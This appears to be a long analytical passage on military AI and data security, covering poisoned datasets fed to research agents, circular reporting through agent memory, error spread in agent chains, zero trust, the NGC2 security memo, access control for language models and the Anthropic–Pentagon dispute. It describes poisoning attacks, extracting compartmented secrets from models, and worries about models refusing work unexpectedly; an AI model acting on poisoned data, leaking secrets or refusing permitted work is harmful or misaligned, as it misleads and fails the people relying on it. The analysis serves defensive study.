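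A second model is therefore worth having, mainly as protection against one bad model. It may be more useful for detecting disagreements than for voting on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that ran two programs to control parts of the wings. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways had a similar system that turned the signals red when there was a disagreement. A targeting platform could likewise send a case to a person whenever two models disagreed. It would miss errors that both models share, but it wouldn't have to determine which model was right.

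### Corrupted data that several tools read

Using different models gives little protection if they all rely on the same bad source. Suppose a headquarters buys a commercial record of truck traffic. One tool uses it to predict supply routes, another to choose which bridges to strike, and a third to estimate how much ammunition the enemy has left. If an opponent has altered the record, all three tools will make errors that are consistent with each other.

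Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested something similar with scientific data. They altered copies of real datasets on five topics, such as the safety of self-driving cars, and gave them misleading descriptions. They placed these copies where AI research agents would find them but the public could not. Then they gave agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ordinary research questions that didn't mention any dataset.

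In about half of the 450 runs, the agent's final report presented the false finding without warning. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Every supplier's agent was susceptible, with rates ranging from 31% for OpenAI's to 62% for Google's. The agents sometimes questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the altered one.

Military feeds should be harder for an enemy to reach than public repositories. But they can include commercial data. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon's teams sometimes supplied such data within a day, and it is difficult to check where a source came from that quickly. A source can also become inaccurate without enemy interference, as the old label on the Minab school did.

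Corrupting the data that a model learns from appears to be harder than corrupting what it reads later. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) altered some of the images used to train software that recognizes military vehicles. The attack worked only when they altered a substantial portion of the images, and they questioned how practical that would be. This is only mildly reassuring, because their dataset was small and they tried one kind of attack on one kind of model. Most existing methods of detecting altered images also did poorly, although the team's own method was more promising.

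Careful control of internal data can also create false confidence. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the German armed forces use a search tool whose maker claims it cannot invent answers because it draws on validated internal documents. Relying on those documents may reduce invention, but it doesn't help when a validated document is wrong. The Minab record, for example, had passed several reviews.

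### AI output that returns as evidence

A model's own output can also corrupt the data that other tools use. Suppose a language model summarizes a vague report about a warehouse as "probable missile storage", and the platform saves the summary in the warehouse's record. Another tool later searches the record, finds both the report and the summary, and counts them as two sources for missile storage. An analyst sees the higher confidence score and writes a third document, even though the original report is still the only evidence.

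AI systems can reproduce what intelligence officers call circular reporting, in which one rumor comes back through several channels and so seems confirmed. With AI, this can happen many times a day, and the rumor can spread without anyone believing it.

Agents are especially prone to this because many of them keep notes and consult them later. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can retrieve a mistake from an earlier task and repeat it. The agent may also infer a general rule from the mistake, act on the rule, and then store the results as further experience. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies this loop mathematically in a store where an agent can add notes but never delete them, so correct entries can only dilute the false ones. The largest possible share of false entries is:

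f = (false entries at the start + entries the agent adds) / (entries at the start + entries the agent adds + verified entries from outside)

If an agent adds 500 records to a store of 1,000 that already contains ten false ones, the false share could rise from 1% to 34% in the worst case, where every new record is false. Adding 500 verified records as well would lower that only to about 26%. A real agent would do much better, but the example shows why adding good records helps little when nobody removes the false ones.

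The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a well-designed store resolves contradictions, removes duplicates and sometimes deletes entries, though one bad entry can still affect many later steps. For a military database, the most important protection is probably to label every entry as observed by a person or inferred by a model, and to record what each inference was based on. Anyone who counted the original observations instead of the documents would then see that the warehouse has one source.

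### Errors between agents

The Pentagon's Agent Network is supposed to turn a stream of intelligence into options for commanders. A chain of agents built for this purpose could produce a badly wrong result without any one agent making a large mistake. The first might report a "possible launcher", the second might drop the word "possible" to save space, and the third might plan a strike on a launcher.

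Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error. If no agent corrects another's errors, the chance of at least one error at the end is almost 10%. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, the chance falls to just under 4%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether later agents check earlier work or accept it.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by planting one small error in the instructions of the first agent in a group and counting how many agents adopted it. In chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In groups where an agent received messages from several others, repetition reinforced the error. An agent that receives the same false claim from three other agents may treat it as three confirmations, even if all three got it from the same source.

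Errors don't always grow as they pass along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures the ratio of errors at the end of a chain to errors at its start, and a ratio below one means the chain has partly corrected itself. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied six arrangements of agents and predicted fairly well which conditions would spread errors by first measuring how individual agents responded to bad input. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, against 0.47 for a simpler method. All their agents used models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a mixed group.

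The prediction result is encouraging because a military could find the weak agent in a chain before using the chain. That agent would be much harder to identify if the military tested only the final answer.

### Should the military have its own models?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies train on very large datasets. Their central concern is traceability. Armed forces normally require a record of where every part of a critical system came from, but no one can produce one for a model that learned from much of the internet and from the ratings of many anonymous workers. An opponent could have planted harmful material in the internet data or the ratings, and the military might not find it before the model was in use.

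Personal data is another concern, because commercial models may contain information about soldiers and citizens. Researchers have shown that outsiders can extract some training data from a model's answers alone. An opponent with access to the same commercial model could use it for surveillance or to look for weaknesses in the military version.

The traceability argument is strong, but the case for a separate model as the remedy is weaker, partly for reasons Khlaaf and colleagues concede. A model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and an opponent who could observe its answers could still extract data from it. They also say that attacks on one foundation model can carry over to others. If so, a military model built the same way might be vulnerable to them too.

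A separate model may also be less capable. Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military recognition software without pretrained models or public data is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. Secrecy would also limit testing. Millions of people use the leading commercial models and complain when they fail, while a classified model might have a few thousand users who can't discuss its faults in public. A model trained mainly on military records would also learn whatever errors those records contain.

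Whether the military can train a model on its own data depends on the task. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that narrow models built for one military purpose can outperform general ones at it. The military could plausibly collect and trace its own images to train a detector for a particular type of launcher. A model that has to read messages in dozens of languages probably needs broad data that only a few companies have. As a compromise, the military can run a copy of a commercial model on a classified network, which keeps its questions private but doesn't change what the model has already learned.

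### Reviewers who read the same summary

Human review should catch some of these errors, but AI can make the reviewers less independent of each other. Suppose a 40-page file on a target warehouse includes one note that the building has a clinic on its upper floor. A language model condenses the file to a page and leaves out the note. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander all read that page. The lawyer may apply the law correctly and still approve the strike, because the page describes an ordinary warehouse.

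The summary is a common cause of error, like an outdated record that every reviewer consults. Suppose it omits such notes in 5% of files. Three reviewers who read only the summary would then all miss the note at least 5% of the time, however careful they were. If one of them read the original file instead, and each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of overlooking a note that was there, all three would miss it about 0.6% of the time.

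*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on how people work with AI in medicine, journalism, defense and other fields. It describes "false convergence", in which a team settles on a wrong conclusion too early because the AI's output sounds fluent and certain. In defense, it warns, people under stress may leave moral and legal judgment to a system that seems objective. Asking the software to explain its output can make matters worse, since a busy reader may only skim a long explanation.

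The paper is a synthesis, so it shows that these problems recur across fields but does not measure how often they occur in a headquarters. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which people stop using an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Telling officers to distrust the summary would therefore be a poor solution. A more direct one would be to give one reviewer the original documents and ask for a judgment before that person sees the summary.

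*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes an imagined case of how several of these failures could combine. An electricity company's AI assistant reads a manual that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery. A military equivalent would be a strike officer accepting an AI recommendation based on an altered list of protected sites.

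### When AI catches the error

The same ability to read many sources quickly can expose errors that people miss. Gyevnár and colleagues found that ordinary agents rarely noticed altered data, so they had agents check every dataset for papers that cited it, signs that other people had used it, odd statistical patterns, and conflicts with related data. With these checks, the false finding no longer went unchallenged in any run, and the agents flagged the manipulation in 77% of runs.

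Telling the agents to be rigorous and skeptical had worked less well, leaving an unchallenged false finding in 17% of runs. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with other datasets and simple statistical oddities. An agent can look for these in every file, while a person at a busy headquarters might check a few. Even with the checks, the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to alter several sources at once.

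Agreement between models can also be a clue that the official record is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found one test question on which all 37 language models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and six others on which 36 did. At least some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. If the models had seen the answer key first, they might have deferred to it.

A military could ask a model what a building is before showing it the target list. The answer would be an independent check on the list only if the model's sources had not been copied from it.

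## Can segmentation contain a breach and still let data through?

Segmentation can limit how far an intruder gets and still let through most of the data that commanders need. For this to work, data must move quickly between zones, and intruders must not reach the software that manages those transfers. AI makes containment harder, because a model trained on secrets from several compartments may reveal them to someone with access to only one.

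### How an intruder moves through a flat network

In a flat network, almost any computer can contact any other. Suppose a supply clerk at a headquarters opens an infected attachment, and an intruder gains control of the clerk's laptop. The laptop holds little of interest, but a technician once logged in to repair it, and it still stores the technician's credentials, which work on hundreds of machines. The intruder scans the network, finds the server with the target files and logs in as the technician, which looks like routine maintenance in the server's records. Security specialists call this kind of movement between machines lateral movement.

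Segmentation would put the laptop in a supply zone and the target files in a different zone, with a firewall between them that passes only certain traffic, such as fuel requests in a fixed format. The technician would need a different account for each zone. Microsegmentation uses much smaller zones, each containing a single application or server.

Each crossing also gives defenders a chance to spot the intruder. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches 30% of intruders at each crossing. An intruder who has to make three crossings then has about a 34% chance of getting through unnoticed (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). But if one stolen password opens all three and the monitoring misses the same intruders each time, the chance is still 70%.

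Maggie Smith and Jason Atwell, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, made a similar argument against connecting every service's systems. They suggested that a decentralized system may be more secure because access to one part does not give access to the rest. Their example was the satellite internet company Viasat. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled modems on Viasat's European network, including some that Ukraine's defense establishment used, most likely through a corrupted software update. The distance between the modems did not protect them because they took their updates from one central system.

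The US Air Force may have had a similar weakness. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the service had, within the past month or so, discovered an intrusion into its main cloud. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026) adds that, according to one of Reuters's anonymous sources, the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the rest of the cloud.

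Cloud One hosts scores of applications, including one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations and another that gathers air defense radar data from across North America. Boundaries between those applications would give little protection against an intruder who can change the boundaries. The control plane therefore needs stricter protection than any application it manages. Containing the breach also prevented staff from updating existing applications at a time when companies were disclosing serious software flaws.

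### Zero trust and access by attribute

Zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. Managers must therefore keep checking users and their devices as they move through it (DefenseScoop, 2024). In the example above, the server would check which computer the request came from and whether the technician had any reason to open target files, in addition to the technician's password.

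Attribute-based access is one way to make that decision. Software compares facts about the user with labels on the data. For a user u and a document d, a simple version of the rule allows access only if all three of these are true:

L(u) ≥ L(d), C(d) ⊆ C(u), n(u) ∈ R(d)

L is the clearance or classification level, and C is the set of compartments, so the user needs access to every compartment the document draws from. The last condition requires the user's nationality, n, to be on the document's list of permitted countries, R. Real systems would add conditions such as the user's current assignment and the state of the device.

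A computer can apply a rule like this in a fraction of a second, but a wrong label will produce the wrong decision every time. If someone marks a report "US only" out of habit, the software will keep it from a British officer who needs it.

### One report from Top Secret to Secret

A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway between networks with different classification levels. Suppose a satellite image on a Top Secret network shows the missile launcher that a strike cell on a Secret network is looking for. No military appears to have published typical times for moving an image through such a gateway, so the times below are invented.

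| Check | Purpose | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Login and device check | Confirm who is sending the report, and from which computer | 2 seconds |
| Access rule | Confirm that the analyst may open and export it | 1 second |
| Rewriting | Remove details that would reveal what the satellite can do | 8 minutes |
| Release review | Have a second person confirm the lower classification | 12 minutes, including the wait |
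| Format check | Reject unexpected content and rebuild the message from its permitted fields | 2 seconds |
| Content scan | Look for malicious code and forbidden terms | 5 seconds |
| One-way transfer | Move the message through hardware that has no return path | 1 second |
| Access rule on the Secret network | Decide which users may open it | 1 second |

On these figures, the automated checks take 12 seconds and human review takes 20 minutes, which is long enough for a launcher to leave. Faster gateways would therefore barely help. The satellite's owners could save more time by agreeing in advance that a message containing only a location, a time and a type of object can cross without individual review.

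The short format would leave out an analyst's comment that the launcher might be a decoy unless it had a field for uncertainty. Very precise coordinates could reveal how good the satellite is, so its owners might insist on rounding them. Someone would then have to measure the location again before a strike.

When data moves in the other direction, toward a more trusted network, the people guarding that network worry less about leaks than about malicious or false material coming in. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton runs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which defends SIPRNet, the military's main Secret-level network. According to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, Stanton said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" into SIPRNet. But he wants commanders to be able to accept risky data within their own areas, and anything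 that later moves into the wider network would have to pass a security check.

This seems a sensible compromise. A corps in a fight may reasonably use a feed that nobody has fully checked, and headquarters on another continent should not have to share the risk. But it works only if the data carries a record of where it came from. If the corps combines the unchecked feed with good data and sends on the result, a scan for malicious code won't detect a false location from the feed.

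### The 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy requires the military to reach a "target level" of zero trust, made up of 91 outcomes, by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 30, 2027). The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* lists microsegmentation, new network gateways and identity management among its priorities.

The latest department-wide figure appears to be from February 2025, when the military's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. To finish the other 86% in the remaining 31 months, they needed to complete almost three percentage points a month, at least five times their average pace since 2022. That comparison is a little unfair, since planning comes first and many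 activities could finish together near the end. Still, officials had been more optimistic than that pace would justify. David McKeown, who led the effort, had told the Pentagon's news service that "we have made great progress", and in 2024 officials had wanted to beat the deadline.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) identified identity management and data tagging as particular difficulties. Access rules need both because they compare a user's identity with a document's tags. In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. DISA called such a system the "critical first layer" of zero trust, according to Mitchell's *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (2026). The late search makes it doubtful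 that the whole department will have one dependable way to check identities by September, although individual services have their own systems.

The deadline still stood in June 2026, when the Army described an AI tool it had built to speed up the transition (Hochenberg (2026), in *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*). After the Cloud One breach, experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state (Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*). Completing 91 items would show that the military had installed certain protections, but to find out whether they stop an intruder, teams would have to attack the networks and see how far they got.

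Stanton worried more about people. He said it was "a dream" to give a combatant command a complex zero-trust network without training its staff and expect them to get data to the right place in time. He also argued that defenders would have to use AI agents and change network settings automatically to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, but that this would be dangerous on today's networks because one change can have unexpected effects elsewhere. His solution was to standardize the networks, which would make them easier to understand and defend but could also leave many of them with the same flaw.

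### The NGC2 memo

NGC2, the Army's new command platform, shows that a military can connect users to shared data before it can control their access. "We cannot control who sees what," Gabriele Chiulli wrote in an internal memo on the prototype's security signed on September 5, 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer and the official responsible for authorizing the prototype, added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

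Any authorized user could open every application and see all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The platform kept no log of what users did, so if someone copied classified files, investigators might never learn which ones. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

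Together, these problems could let an intruder enter through a flawed application, reach everything through the open access, and go unnoticed because there were no logs. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could plausibly gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Chiulli's explanation, quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, was a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Anduril had boasted that its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

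Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir, its partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities "in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor find and reduce problems (Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). About four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Reuters he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that the developers had fixed many issues within days or weeks (Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

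None of these replies shows that Chiulli was wrong in September. Anduril's reply implies that the description had once been accurate. Palantir's covers only its own product, while Chiulli was judging the whole system, including other companies' applications and the way the parts fit together. Garciga's answer about applications doesn't establish whether the platform had begun to restrict users by clearance. But the 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment may not all give an attacker a way in, since code scanners often flag harmless code. The system was also a prototype, and that is the best stage to find such faults.

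Later tests offer some evidence of improvement. Army evaluators reported that an exercise in January and February 2026 validated key capabilities in all four of NGC2's layers. But they listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a task for future tests, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

By the desert trial in July, the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is the most concrete sign of progress,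 because Chiulli mainly feared an intruder nobody could see.

The Army does not appear to have published a test of Chiulli's first complaint. Testers could do this simply by having someone with a low clearance try to open restricted files and checking that the platform blocked and recorded the attempt. They should also count how often it blocked people who were entitled to the data. DefenseScoop reports that some applications in the desert did not show soldiers all the data they needed. Either a broken feed or an overly strict access rule could explain that, and both would look the same on a soldier's screen.

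Security checks can also fail because soldiers can't use them. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background.

In late 2025 Congress considered holding back half of NGC2's development funding until it had sufficient proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times. Army leaders kept pressing for speed, and one said after the July trial that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough", according to the U.S. Army. But the memo doesn't really show that the Army had to choose between speed and security. If Garciga is right, the Army fixed most of the problems in weeks, a short delay compared with a rollout it hopes to finish in 2032. Anduril's software has since become the common data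 layer for the whole program, so the same faults would have been much harder to fix later.

### Access control for AI models

A database can check each record's label against a user's permissions, but a trained language model contains no separate records to check. Training on each document adjusts the same large set of numbers, called parameters, so what the model learns from one compartment is mixed with everything else it learns. If it was trained on secret files about both submarines and satellites, an officer cleared only for satellites might get submarine secrets out of it by asking the right question.

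The safest solution is a separate model for each combination of compartments, trained only on data that its users may see. *SecureLLM* (2024) says this would guarantee security but calls it impractical, because the number of models grows exponentially. With n compartments there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten compartments. But a headquarters would need models only for the combinations its staff actually hold. If 15 combinations cover everyone, 15 models might be practical for a few very sensitive jobs.

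Another method keeps secrets out of the training data. When a user asks a question, software searches a document store and gives a general model only the documents that user may open. *Permit* (2026) describes filtering retrieved documents, or removing sensitive fields from the answer, as common practice. Filtering documents before the model receives them is much safer, because a model given a secret can paraphrase it in words that a later filter misses. If an officer loses a clearance, the change also takes effect with the next question, whereas removing a fact from a trained model may require retraining.

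Permission-limited retrieval depends on ordinary access controls. On the NGC2 prototype that Chiulli reviewed, it would have let everything through. The search tool also has to use the permissions of the person asking rather than its own, which may be much broader. And if an AI agent saves notes from one officer's session and uses them in another's, the notes need labels too.

An answer that draws on several documents should carry the highest classification among them, require access to all of their compartments, and go only to countries that every document permits. If one report is releasable only to Australia and another only to Japan, an answer that combines them can go to neither country. AI could therefore create new silos while breaking down old ones, because more of what a headquarters reads would be combined answers with very restrictive labels. Listing the source of each sentence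 would help, since staff could then release part of an answer.

Some researchers give each compartment its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on that compartment's data and attached to a general model. Each user's session would load only the permitted adapters, so a secret in any other adapter couldn't leak. Questions that need two adapters at once are harder to handle. *SecureLLM* tested this by having models turn plain-language questions into database queries that spanned several silos. Language models had great difficulty with the task, and the project had to develop new ways of combining the components.

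Dividing up a model after training looks even less promising. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general abilities without making the model worse. It proposes instead to steer the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. This may keep the model more useful, but it leaves the restricted knowledge in the model.

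Training a model to refuse unauthorized questions has the same weakness. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that a model may seem to respect access limits but then fail on real data or detailed policies. It therefore tests models against formal database permissions and examines whether a separate permission check works better than leaving the decision to the model that writes the answer.

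| Method | Needed for ten compartments | Can a user's session reach a forbidden secret? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Up to 1,023 models | No, if the training data was labeled correctly | Cost, and less data for each model |
| Retrieval limited by permission | One model and a labeled document store | No, if the labels and filter work | Depends on every label and permission |
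| One adapter per compartment | One model and ten adapters | No, if the software loads the right adapters | Trouble with questions that span compartments |
| One model that steers or refuses | One model | Yes | A clever question may get around the controls |

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these methods on military data. For most headquarters work, retrieval is probably the best choice, because staff mainly need current facts they can trace to a document. Adapters make more sense for skills, such as interpreting a particular kind of radar signal. Refusal training is a useful extra protection, but a military shouldn't rely on it to keep a secret from someone who is trying to get it.

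Congress has required a Pentagon-wide AI security policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must cover unauthorized access, poisoned data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

### Secrets made from harmless pieces

Even with perfect permissions, people can work out a secret from information they are allowed to see. Suppose an opponent wants to know which of 216 airfields will receive a bomber unit. An unusual fuel delivery, a block of hotel bookings and a runway repair are each unclassified, and each occurs at one airfield in six. If they occur independently, the fuel delivery narrows the list to 36, the hotel bookings to six and the runway repair to one.

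Labeling a combined answer with the highest classification among its sources fails here, because an answer drawn from three unclassified documents would still be labeled unclassified. People have always been able to piece together sensitive information this way, but a language model can do it across thousands of documents in minutes, for an insider or for an enemy with leaked files.

No remedy is very good. US officials can classify a collection of items that are harmless individually, but somebody has to foresee which collection matters. Software could check each answer for secrets that the user isn't cleared to know, but the checker would need access to those secrets, which would make it a target. Logging queries is more practical. A user who asks about fuel, hotels and runways at the same airfield could prompt a closer look, though an innocent logistics planner might ask the same questions.

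Banning such combinations would also defeat much of the purpose of MSS, since finding a launcher often means combining small clues. The military has to decide who may combine which data, and that is harder to write into a rule than who may open a file.

The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to decide the labels. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an Air Force system called ACME, with a small deployment within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). In his memo, Feinberg blamed existing procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes".

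Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could correct many labels and that most information isn't very sensitive. But he warned that AI could misclassify material faster, and that an enemy might piece together secrets from newly declassified fragments or steal shared information from an ally with weaker security. The department has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. If ACME processed all of it and marked one page in a thousand too low, 140,000 pages would be mislabeled, and every access rule and retrieval filter would then rely on those labels.

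### When a boundary becomes a silo

The Pentagon's leadership, Congress and the Army are all pressing to open up data. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy already requires offices to justify withholding data. Congress created a working group to set common data definitions across the department, and it limited funding for CJADC2 until the Pentagon provides the kind of framework that GAO had found missing. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey gave the Army's practical reason for NGC2, complaining that data was "siloed in all these different places".

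Security policy is becoming more centralized as well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) set up cybersecurity governance for national security systems. It applies to military, intelligence and civilian networks that handle classified data, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*. The article also quotes a former official who warned that many agencies still have fragmented logs and tools "that do not talk to each other". Common rules should make it easier to move data between a military headquarters and an intelligence agency, since each would know how the other protects it.

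Segmentation doesn't remove every reason to keep military and intelligence systems separate. US military operations and intelligence activities rest partly on different laws, and different committees of Congress oversee them. An agency may hold information about an American that it can lawfully use for one purpose but not another. Clearance alone doesn't determine whether a targeting officer may search that information, so it needs a label stating its permitted purpose that stays with it wherever it is sent, as a classification label does.

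A boundary becomes a harmful silo when people entitled to the data can't get it, or get it too late. The 20-minute crossing in the example above would be too slow for a strike cell chasing a launcher, but it would barely affect a cell reviewing a fixed building next week. A single time limit for all transfers therefore makes little sense, and neither does a general order to break down stovepipes.

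People also can't request data they don't know exists, and the analyst's note about the Minab school sat in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. In such cases, a gateway could pass a short alert saying that another office has a conflicting entry for the location, with a contact but not the entry itself. The alert would still reveal that somebody had been watching the site. That would be too much to disclose for a few intelligence sources, but for a building on a strike list, the benefit would usually justify the risk.

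## What happens when a supplier, model or data centre drops out?

The Pentagon ordered the AI company Anthropic's technology removed from its systems in March 2026. Six months later it had still not finished removing Anthropic's model, Claude, and had used it to help fight a war in the meantime. Replacing a whole command platform or the data layer beneath it would take longer, because a language model is one of the easier parts to replace. Yet a missile or a bad software update can disable data centers and satellite links within minutes.

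### How Claude reached classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American. It did so through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. GZERO Media (2026) dates Claude's use in MSS to July 2025.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If Claude had suddenly become unavailable, the map, data feeds and computer-vision models would have kept working, but more slowly. If language models really had made targeting five times faster, a staff handling 340 targets a day would have handled about 68 without them.

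For more than a year, no other large language model was publicly known to be running on those networks. In the last week of February 2026, as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon was collapsing, Elon Musk's xAI became the second company to win approval. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, has since said that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor". According to Vincent, he told reporters that this was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors.

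### The contract dispute

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. It still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. These prohibitions were incompatible with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy, which required AI contracts to allow any lawful use.

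Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the prohibitions in February. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He was also concerned that AI surveillance can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which the law did not anticipate.

The Pentagon's objection was mostly practical. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that many cases fall in a gray area between permitted and prohibited uses, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use with a company or have Claude block an application unexpectedly. The disagreement had sharpened because the military had recently used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

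According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Michael added that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both disputed uses, and that people eventually had to trust the military to do the right thing. These rules protect less against autonomous weapons than he suggested, because the Pentagon's directive requires senior review of such weapons but does not ban them. A secretary can also change Pentagon policy without the supplier's agreement, which a change to a contract would require.

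The Pentagon still had a reasonable worry about who would interpret the contract. Suppose an air-defense system fires on incoming missiles with nobody approving each shot. Anthropic and the Pentagon might disagree about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and a commander under attack could not wait for lawyers to settle the question. Agreeing on precise definitions in advance would have removed some of this uncertainty, though probably not all.

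OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted terms that allowed any lawful use. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines", so changing suppliers did not necessarily resolve the dispute.

### The designation and two court rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new terms. The company refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider.

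The contractor ban extended the loss to firms that were not involved in the dispute. Some defense technology companies switched to other models within days, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026).

Because the Pentagon had used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in northern California, ruled for the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Her order blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On this view, a government may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its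 other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear it. On September 25 that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

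That risk is worth taking seriously, and it could arise in two ways. A company might switch its model off remotely, or the model might refuse a request because of its training. Anthropic told the courts in March that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the military's classified systems. If that is right, remote shutdown is not a risk there, though the company could still decline to supply the next version. Refusals remain possible with any supplier, since every major company trains its models to refuse some requests. Military staff can look for refusals by testing the model on realistic tasks before they depend on it.

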